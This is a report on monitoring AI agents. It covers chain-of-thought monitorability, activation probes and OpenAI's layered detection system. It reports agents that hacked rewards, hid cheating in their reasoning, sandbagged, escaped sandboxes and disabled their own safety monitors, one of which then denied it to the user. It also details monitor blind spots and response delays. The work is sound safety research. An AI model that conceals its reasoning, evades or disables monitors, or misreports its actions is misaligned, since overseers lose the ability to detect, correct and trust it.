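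These studies tested models on answering exam questions and grading answers, so the correlation between monitors of agents could be higher or lower. But the likely causes of correlation also apply to monitors. Models learn from similar text and may pick up the same misconceptions, and two monitors that read the same record lack the same facts. If the record doesn't show that a manager approved the two chair orders, both monitors may raise a false alarm, however different their networks are.

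Giving the monitors different evidence should help more than changing the model. One monitor could read the agent's commands while another checks which computers the agent contacted. A developer can measure the remaining overlap by running both monitors on harmless trajectories and counting how many of the first monitor's false alerts the second also raises. If the monitors in the example were independent, the second would raise about 1 in 100 of the first's false alerts.

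Shared misses are harder to measure because nobody knows where the missed cases are. In the example, the first monitor misses ten real cases, which are hidden among about 990,000 trajectories that raised no alert. A person who checked 10,000 of these trajectories at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Developers who layer monitors therefore have to estimate recall largely from past incidents and constructed cases, and that estimate may be too high for exploratory actions that don't resemble those incidents or cases.

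## Detecting exploratory actions from reasoning text and internal activity

Two monitors that read the same commands tend to miss the same cases, so developers look for other evidence of what an agent is doing. Most leading language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text, known as the chain of thought. Developers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers it calculates as it runs. Either may show the purpose of an action. An agent that opens a settings file to fix an error runs the same command as one searching for passwords, but their reasoning beforehand may differ.

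### Why reasoning text is informative

An agent's reasoning can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent can't get a program to pass its tests and writes that it will replace them with empty ones. A monitor that reads this reasoning can raise an alert before any file changes. If the monitor had only the command, it would have to work out whether the edit was a legitimate repair.

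A model often has to write out part of its work on hard tasks. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so one with 100 layers can carry out roughly 100 steps of calculation in sequence before it must choose the next token. Because that token becomes part of the input, the model can carry out up to 100,000 steps in sequence by writing 1,000 tokens. Any chain of calculation longer than about 100 steps has to pass through the text at some point.

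Reasoning text doesn't have to include every step for a monitor to use it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the evidence it sees, whether the agent did a given thing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect the model's actual calculation. For example, a model doing a long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that also knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Monitoring fails when the text leaves out information the monitor needs or expresses it in a way the monitor can't understand.

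OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives another reason to expect the reasoning text to be useful. Reinforcement learning favours reasoning that helps the model get a high reward, so the text should contain ideas the model uses. If training never penalises the reasoning itself, the model also has little incentive to leave anything out.

### What happened when OpenAI penalised reasoning

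In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported what happens when training does penalise it. They were training a reasoning model related to o3-mini on programming tasks, and two reward hacks had become common. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. The researchers had GPT-4o, a less capable model, read each attempt and decide whether the agent was trying to get round the tests. GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. It could monitor the stronger model because that model often wrote plainly that it was going to cheat.

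The researchers then reduced the reward for attempts that the monitor flagged. A little of this training made the agent cheat less and solve more tasks properly. With more training, the agent went back to cheating but no longer wrote that it was doing so, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

Selection is enough to explain this result. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task it can't solve honestly. It fails 900 times, cheats and says so 95 times, and cheats without saying so 5 times. A monitor that flags the 95 has a recall of 95%. If flagged attempts get no reward, only the 5 silent cheating attempts get any, and training makes attempts like those more common. If their share doubled seven times, it would rise from 0.5% to 64%. If the other kinds of attempt shrank in proportion, open cheating would fall to 3.4% of attempts and the monitor's recall to about 5%.

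This can happen without anyone training the agent to conceal anything, and without the agent planning it. Perhaps the 5 silent attempts merely described the trick as a simplification of the tests. Training can reinforce such differences between attempts, just as it reinforces the reward hacks themselves.

Without the penalty, all 100 cheating attempts would have earned the same reward. Training would have made both the cheating the monitor catches and the cheating it misses more common, but the monitor's recall would have stayed near 95%, so the developer could have seen the problem and fixed the scorer. Leaving the reward unchanged after an alert preserves the evidence, but it also reinforces some bad behaviour for a while.

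### Three kinds of test

The study with the model related to o3-mini covered one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of task. In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each one, the model under test does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
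|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing, such as adding a hint to a question | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with only a few known solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Set a task where they can check a property of the result, such as cheating | Whether the result has that property |

The outcome-property tests most closely resemble the task of detecting exploratory actions. They include programming problems that cannot be solved as stated, similar to the tasks that led OpenAI's agents to look for other ways to complete them.

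The researchers summarise each test in a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same definition, the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. A monitor that guesses can expect to score at most 0.25, which is the expected score for tossing a coin.

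The g-mean² score ignores how common the misbehaviour is. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.89 even when misbehaviour is so rare that almost all its alerts are false. A high score shows that the evidence is informative, but a developer still has to work out how many alerts people would need to check.

#### When the behaviour itself is uncertain

Intervention tests need an extra calculation to estimate how often the hint caused the answer. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The hint raises the rate by 30 percentage points, so it accounts for 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the cases where the model gives that answer with the hint. In the other 40%, the model would have given the same answer anyway, so the monitor has no influence to find.

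Random variation makes this harder. The researchers put each question to the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the hint has no effect and the true rate is 20%, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points and will often be above zero by chance. The original method kept every question with a positive difference, so it often penalised a monitor for missing an influence that didn't exist.

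Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60% of the answers to decide whether a question shows a clear effect and the rest to calculate its score. If they had used the same answers for both, they would have selected questions where chance had exaggerated the effect.

The correction changed the original finding that monitorability fell late in one large training run on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The new analysis showed that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging in response to the change. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions showed a clear effect, too few for a reliable score. Anyone who trusted the original graph would have thought the model was learning to hide its reasoning. This problem will probably become more common, because researchers have fewer cases for testing a monitor when a model misbehaves less.

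#### What the tests found in 2025

OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether models change their answers to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

More capable monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. Monitors improved faster with extra reasoning when they could read the agent's chain of thought. This is encouraging for developers who want a trusted but weaker model to watch a stronger one, because they can give the weaker model more computing time.

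In the two large OpenAI training runs that the researchers examined, monitorability rose in the early steps of reinforcement learning and then changed little. They stress that two runs are a small sample and that much longer training could have a different effect.

Model size had a clearer effect on monitoring. OpenAI trained a series of models using amounts of computing that varied by a factor of 100 and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly, probably because the large one could do more of the computation inside the network. A developer could therefore choose the small model to make monitoring easier, but it would need more computing time and be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only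 once and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend.

OpenAI also asked the agent about its work afterwards, for example whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors did better when they could read the agent's reasoning about these questions, especially if it had originally reasoned very little. The agent's replies alone helped less, so it apparently revealed more in its reasoning than it told the user. A developer could use such questions to decide which alerts a person should look at first, but by then the agent may already have acted.

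### Reasoning graded by accident

After the 2025 experiment, OpenAI tried to avoid putting strong pressure on its models' reasoning. But in 2026 it disclosed that in some reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that scored the attempts had been able to read the chain of thought. It found these errors with a program it built to check past training runs. OpenAI also checked whether access to the reasoning had changed the scores and whether the trained models had become harder to monitor, and concluded that significant damage was unlikely.

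Staff at the safety group Redwood Research reviewed a draft and mostly agreed. They estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The evidence ruled out a large effect but could have missed a small one. The scoring models already disagreed at times when given slightly different instructions, which could hide a change in 1% of the scores.

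A small effect could still matter because training runs are so large. In the reviewers' illustration, a run contains 10 trillion tokens, the error affects 1.5% of them, and access to the reasoning changes 1% of those scores. That leaves

10 trillion × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

of training under pressure on the reasoning, which may be more than most published experiments on the subject have used. OpenAI ran experiments of its own in which even larger amounts of such training usually did no visible harm. But different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds. If a model had mentioned a worrying goal in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and then stopped, the average monitorability score would hardly move. The reviewers thought it unlikely, perhaps a 3% chance, that the training had suppressed mentions of this kind. Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal most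 damaging actions, but OpenAI would have lost an early sign of the underlying problem.

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of chains of thought near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

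Preventing such errors removes only one source of pressure. Rewards for a model's final answers can also change its reasoning text, since the same network writes both. If developers train a new model on text from an older one, the new model may learn to leave out the same things.

### GPT-6 Astra

The conclusion that training had done little harm to monitorability held for less than a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists this decline among the most important facts about the model's release.

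The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what it could see:

| Evidence the monitor saw | Astra's average monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Generally lower |

Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's, and sometimes empty, so it often leaves out the evidence that a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap between the models nearly disappeared when their chains of thought were equally long, but in others it remained. When OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a health question, for instance, Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. On impossible programming tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction, whereas Astra often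 described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a mild euphemism is enough to mislead a monitor.

Astra's better results from action monitoring don't fully make up for this. In the health test, the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's lead in two other tests to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

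#### Less need for words

Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete this way, and OpenAI reports that the figure may have risen about tenfold. The evidence for an increase is strong, but its size is not well supported, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to show Astra's limits. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. AISI also warns that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training.

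OpenAI also tested how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Greater control is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it for other purposes. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that, across 12 models, the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of instruction and on the monitorability test.

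OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade a monitor that read its reasoning when instructed to. But in one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught almost every attempt.

#### Fewer alerts, or fewer detections

The decline makes other evidence about Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each redo the last step of 54,218 past programming sessions, with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, missed cases could explain part of that difference. For example, if it caught 90% of Sol's cases and 60% of Astra's, with no false alarms, the true counts would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra.

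Missed cases could account for the whole difference only if the monitor's recall for Astra were less than half its recall for Sol. That is unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data, so Astra probably misbehaves less often in this setting, though the margin is uncertain. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and this exception is relevant to exploration.

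### How long reasoning will remain useful

OpenAI expects monitoring of reasoning to become less reliable. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to depend on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". The disagreement is about how fast it will become less reliable and whether developers can prevent this.

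OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to Astra's greater ability and is fairly confident that it didn't significantly grade the reasoning directly. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that, if this is right, every more capable model will be harder to monitor and the method may not last another year. It also argues that ability is probably not the whole explanation, because the decline was larger than earlier trends would predict. It suggests that other causes, such as accidental pressure on the reasoning, would be better news because OpenAI might be able to correct them.

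Astra's design adds to the concern because it uses recurrent depth, which processes the same text more than once before writing the next token. This lets the model do more calculation steps between tokens, where no monitor can read them. A network with 100 layers that runs twice can do about 200 steps in sequence for each token, and one that runs 100 times can do about 10,000. Pachocki says the depth of OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the effect so far should resemble adding some layers. Critics worry mainly that developers will keep increasing the number of runs because it improves performance.

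More optimistic researchers point to how much of its reasoning Astra still has to write down. OpenAI gave it extra mathematics problems to solve alongside its main task, and a monitor with access to everything detected this extra work whenever the problems required written reasoning. The smaller gap at longer lengths is also consistent with the idea that difficult work leaves traces in the text. OpenAI is trying to find the cause of the decline and reverse it, and several of its researchers want companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning is mostly hidden.

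*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a task can require written reasoning without requiring any of it to be incriminating. Someone planning a crime could safely use a notebook that the police will read if it contained only train times and prices. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would find none in such reasoning.

The objection is sound, but it applies less to long exploratory searches than to short actions. An agent that tries many routes has to keep track of which ones failed and what it might try next. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, has said that they relied heavily on the agents' reasoning. Reasoning will probably stop revealing single, simple actions well before it stops revealing long searches, and a single simple action can also do serious damage.

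### Activation probes

If a model does more of its work between tokens, a monitor could examine that work directly. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal values to detect a property of its behaviour. A developer builds one by collecting examples with known labels, such as honest and cheating answers, and recording the activations at a chosen layer while the model reads or writes each one. The developer then fits a formula such as

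z = w · x + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of cheating. The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The fitting process chooses w and b to give high values of p for the cheating examples and low ones for the honest examples.

A real probe may read thousands of activations, but this example uses two, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = −0.5. If the activations are 1.2 and 0.4, then z is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is 82%. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, z is −0.7 and p is 33%. The developer then uses separate harmless examples to set an alert threshold for p, as with a monitor's suspicion score.

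Probes take little computing time because the network has already calculated the activations. A probe that reads 5,000 activations does 5,000 multiplications, whereas a language model used as a monitor does billions for every token it reads.

It is also easy to build a probe that only appears to work. With 5,000 weights, a linear classifier can almost always separate 5,000 examples perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random, so a perfect score on the training examples is not evidence that the probe works. Testing on new examples solves that problem, but the probe may still have learned the wrong property. For example, it may detect programming instead of cheating if most of the cheating examples involve programming and most of the honest ones involve cookery.

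Probes trained on short inputs can also do poorly on long ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported this in early 2026 for probes that looked for requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to its Gemini models. One likely reason is that averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the few high scores. If 50 suspicious tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.135 in a text of 500 tokens but 0.0504 in a text of 100,000, where a harmless text would average 0.05. New ways of combining the scores helped with long inputs, but the probes also needed more varied training examples to work well in other conditions. Using a probe together with a language model gave good accuracy with little computation. These probes classified users' requests, which is a different problem from detecting what an agent decides to try.

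### A reward-hacking signal inside an agent

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested a probe for single answers as a monitor for an agent. They trained versions of the Qwen model on harmless examples, on examples of reward hacking, or on a mixture. The probe learned to distinguish the activations of the version trained only on harmless examples from those of the version trained only on reward hacking.

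The researchers then put each version in a simulated household where it had to complete tasks by choosing actions. They added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task was complete. The environment recorded when an agent used one of these, so the labels didn't depend on the probe.

| Training examples that showed reward hacking | Average probe score | Actions that exploited the scoring |
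|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score rarely cheated, and the version with the lowest score cheated more often than three of the others. The mismatch was even greater for another model, Falcon. The version trained only on reward hacking had an average score of 0.999 and never cheated, while the harmless version scored 0.075 and cheated in 4.3% of its actions.

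The probe learned to tell which version of the model was writing, which helps explain these results. A high score means that the activations resemble those of a model trained to cheat. When a model gives only a single answer, it may show this resemblance almost exactly when it cheats. But an agent takes many steps, and most offer no opportunity to cheat. Its next action also depends on what it has just observed, which moves are available and how long it has reasoned. Wilhelm and Kao therefore treat the score as a sign of the agent's general tendency, and predicting its next action also requires other information.

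They also used the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and how far the run had gone, to predict each next action. For each set of inputs, they measured how many cases a monitor would catch if it flagged the riskiest 20% of steps.

| Information used for the prediction | Share of bad actions caught | Share of exploiting actions caught |
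|---|---|---|
| Probe scores alone | 19.7% | 67.9% |
| Entropy alone | 25.7% | – |
| Probe scores and entropy | – | 61.4% |
| All internal signals and the situation | 30.6% | 60.3% |

"Bad actions" included invalid moves and steps backwards as well as cheating, and made up 53% of next actions. Flagging a fifth of the steps at random would catch 20% of them, so the probe scores alone were no better than chance at this threshold. Even a perfect monitor could catch only 38% (20/53) by flagging that many steps, so 30.6% is a respectable result. But the probe had learned to detect reward hacking, and there was little reason to expect it to detect invalid moves or steps backwards.

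The researchers conclude that probe scores alone are insufficient, but the evidence is weaker for exploiting actions, where probe scores alone caught the most cases. Adding entropy did improve average precision from 0.134 to 0.156, compared with about 0.025 for guessing. With only 184 exploiting actions among 7,322 steps, small differences may be due to chance. Most alerts were also false, as flagging 20% of the steps would give about 1,464 alerts, of which about 125 would be true.

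Wilhelm and Kao also subtracted the direction associated with reward hacking from the activations during a run. This reduced cheating in some of the versions trained on mixtures, which suggests that the direction influences behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. The effect varied too much between versions and settings for the method to be a general remedy.

### Probes and new kinds of misbehaviour

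The geometry of a linear probe shows when it can detect something that its training examples didn't include. The probe measures how far the activations lie in one direction, given by the weights w. If a new kind of misbehaviour shifts the activations by v, the score z changes by

w · v = |w| × |v| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose a familiar kind of cheating shifts the activations exactly along w and raises z by 4. A new kind with a shift of the same size raises z by 2 if the angle is 60 degrees, and by nothing if it is 90 degrees. Among 5,000 activations, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of only about 0.014, which would raise z by less than 0.06. A probe can therefore detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if the network represents it in a similar way to the familiar ones.

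There is some evidence that networks do this. Wilhelm and Kao cite work showing that models trained to cheat on harmless tasks also misbehaved in other ways, and that related kinds of misbehaviour can share a direction in the activations. Their own probe, trained on written answers, detected cheating by agents. But the cheating was still reward hacking, in a new setting and with actions the researchers had added for the purpose, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect a kind of misbehaviour nobody had thought of.

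Exploration is especially hard to detect because the agent may not represent its action as wrong. A probe trained to detect deception might detect nothing unusual in the agent that took another agent's "GO" message as authorisation during the Hugging Face attack.

A developer can estimate how well a probe transfers to new kinds of misbehaviour by leaving out one known kind at a time. With ten known kinds, the developer trains the probe on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this for each kind. The average result is still likely to be too optimistic, because people had already recognised and labelled all ten. The developer also has to keep the probe's alerts out of the reward. Otherwise, training would favour cheating that the probe doesn't detect, just as training in 2025 favoured cheating without a stated intention.

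Another option is to record activations during normal work and flag later activations that lie far from them, using the Mahalanobis distance or a similar score. This needs no examples of misbehaviour, so it could in principle detect kinds that nobody has described. But like a novelty score for states, it would probably also flag a lot of harmless exploration.

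## A developer's monitoring system in operation

A developer can combine activation probes, reasoning monitors and records of an agent's actions in one system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes such a system, with four automated layers followed by a human response. The early layers use little computing time per case, and the later ones examine fewer cases more thoroughly. The system is designed to detect misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what the company expects, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating a test.

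### One alert, from probe to person

Suppose an agent is taking a test on a computer that should have no internet connection, and a file the agent needs is missing. It finds a way online, downloads the file and finishes the task. In its record of the work, it claims to have found the file in a local folder.

The activation probes check the agent first. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. If a probe flags the agent, the agent's recent work goes to the next layer.

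The next layer also receives a random 5% of the work that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment. If the probes never react to a new kind, each case has a 5% chance of reaching the next layer, and the chance that at least one of 59 cases reaches it is 95%.

The developer can also use the sample to estimate how many cases the probes miss. Suppose the probes flag 100,000 of a million trajectories, and later checks confirm 140 real cases among these. The sample contains 45,000 of the other 900,000 trajectories, or 1 in 20, and checks find 3 real cases there. The probes therefore probably missed about 60 cases and caught 140 of about 200, a recall of about 70%. Because only 3 missed cases were found, the 95% interval for the recall is wide, from about 44% to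 92%. The estimate also leaves out any case that the later checks miss.

OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer for frontier reinforcement learning (the training of its most capable models) and for all internal use of Codex, its programming agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. This gives the second layer more to process, but removes one point at which the system could miss a case.

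The second layer is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted. In the example, it could flag the agent for writing that it would look for a way to get online. If the agent hadn't written this, the reviewer would have to infer its aim from the commands.

A flag from the reviewer triggers an investigating agent, which can read transcripts from before the monitored agent last summarised its work, check what the test was for, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as an escape from a sandbox, and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. If the monitored agent had only found a shortcut for passing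 the test inside its sandbox, the case would probably be more relevant to the alignment investigator.

For sensitive work, including tests, training and internal coding, a fourth layer compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents. Here the network log contains a download at the time the agent claimed to be opening a local folder. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes if paging is on for that kind of work. The teams can then examine the affected machines and contain the incident. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

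### When the checks run and what they cost

OpenAI's descriptions of its monitoring differ because the system changed during the year.

| Description | Work covered | When the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Internal coding agents | After a session ends |
| July 2026 | One long-running model in limited internal use | While the agent works |
| October 2026 | Frontier training, tests, internal coding and some outside use | For frontier training and internal coding, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work |

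*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the March version of OpenAI's monitoring system. That version used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' reasoning and tool use, and it sent suspicious cases to people. The October version covers every training run and test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most work by models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

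An agent can work for hours before its turn ends, and it summarises its earlier work only when it needs room in its context window. OpenAI is therefore moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for frontier training and internal coding. If a harmful action happens at a random point in a 30-minute interval, the next check comes 15 minutes later on average.

A person can take much longer to respond. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic, because there are too many false alarms to keep it on everywhere. A test agent that escaped at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore go without human attention until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, unless an automatic pause stopped it. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody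 dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its agents would add about 20% to the computing needed to run them. This estimate predates the October design, which may need more or less. Probes reduce the computing needed for monitoring by sending less work to the reviewer, which would read only 14.5% of the trajectories in the example above. Wider coverage and more frequent checks require more computing.

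Missing an incident also costs money. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, OpenAI has been searching large quantities of data to find out how far its agents got into outside systems, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. These figures cover different things, so they don't show whether monitoring pays for itself, but the saving from skipping it can be small compared with the cost of investigating later.

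The version for outside customers is weaker. It monitors tool use by the models that OpenAI places above its critical threshold for cyber ability. It can pause a conversation and show the user why, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. However, OpenAI's staff don't routinely review the cases. Some customers also have agreements that OpenAI will not keep their data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

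### Why an alert leaves the reward unchanged

OpenAI doesn't lower the reward for a training attempt that triggers an alert. In the company's 2025 experiment, penalising attempts the monitor had flagged taught the agent to cheat without writing about it.

OpenAI also keeps flagged attempts in the training data. Removing them might seem harmless, since a deleted attempt gets no penalty, but it has much the same effect. Suppose two of eight attempts pass a test by cheating, and the monitor flags only one because the other never mentions the trick. The other six fail. With GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, the three policies give these advantages:

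| Treatment of the flagged attempt | Advantage, flagged cheat | Advantage, unflagged cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward unchanged | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Reward set to zero | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Attempt removed | none | +2.45 |

Only the first treatment gives the agent no reason to prefer cheats that the monitor misses. It also lets monitoring run alongside training, so updates don't have to wait for investigations to finish.

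Interrupting an agent makes this harder. If the system stops a flagged attempt halfway and the attempt receives no reward, the interruption acts as a penalty in training. Pausing the whole run avoids the penalty as long as the developer doesn't score the interrupted attempts as failures.

Some pressure remains even if no alert ever affects a reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training as one of the company's ways of measuring alignment. A developer who abandons training runs with many alerts and continues those with few is selecting for models that the monitor doesn't flag. Choosing among a handful of runs is far weaker selection than updating a model on millions of attempts, but it could still select a model that hides its reasoning instead of one that behaves well, because both produce few alerts.

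### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In its August technical report, OpenAI claimed that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. By October, it had replayed the recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

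The replay is good evidence that the system can recognise that particular series of events. It used records of what real agents did, whereas many tests of monitors use invented trajectories. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. The company had also spent weeks studying the incident before it tested the monitors, so even if nobody adjusted them to fit these records, the people improving them knew which behaviour had been missed.

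A test on one known incident can't give a detection rate. It also doesn't measure how many false alerts the same settings would have produced elsewhere in the company that day, which affects how quickly a person would have dealt with the real alert.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as believing that the warning would have given responders time to interrupt the agents "well before" they could reach external services. Thirty hours is plenty of time if someone acts on the alert, but in June OpenAI staff let the test continue after an alert about the agents' message board. A replay also uses a fixed record, so it can't show whether an attempt to stop the agents would have worked.

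### The breach of 20 September

A real incident on 20 September tested both detection and interruption. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had misconfigured DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and the model used it to connect. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

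This is stronger evidence of detection than the replay, because the monitors had to find the breach among everything else that was happening. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* presents the quick response as an advantage that let the team investigate during the run, which was still under way partly because an automatic stop had failed. The run went on for about two and a half hours.

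The time for which an agent stays active after a breach is roughly

time active = time until the alert + time until a person responds + time until the stop takes effect

The first two parts, the alert and the response, came to at most 18 minutes in September. Making both instant would have saved only that time, while a working stop could have saved more than two hours.

Detection and interruption are separate abilities, and a developer has to test both. Even when a monitor correctly identifies a breach, the software meant to stop the run can fail for an unrelated reason, and a reliable stop button doesn't help if nobody knows to press it. The July replay measured only detection, so it isn't evidence that responders would have stopped the agents in time. What happened in September gives some reason to doubt that they would have, although OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

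OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning after the breach and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October. The pause prevented further incidents in the affected runs while the company worked on containment, but it was much slower and more expensive than stopping one run.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The system also depends on software that the agents may be able to change. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work. In the first, on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the company's chat service, and treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second, discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was adapting a program to match an existing one. It removed the program's connection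 to the monitor and then told the user that it hadn't.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company didn't place the two main cases in its most severe category. Neither agent seems to have been trying to reach anything the monitor would have blocked.

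OpenAI is considering two explanations. The agents may have been overzealous and applied an instruction about messages or matching code more widely than the person intended. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company calls one version of this "benign" over-persistence. Alternatively, the models may tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

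Some of the evidence fits either account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI as saying that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards before reading routine instructions as permission to weaken them. Either an overzealous agent or one looking for an excuse might do that. The false denial to the user looks more suspicious, but agents also make false claims about work unrelated to monitoring, such as saying they completed tasks when they did not.

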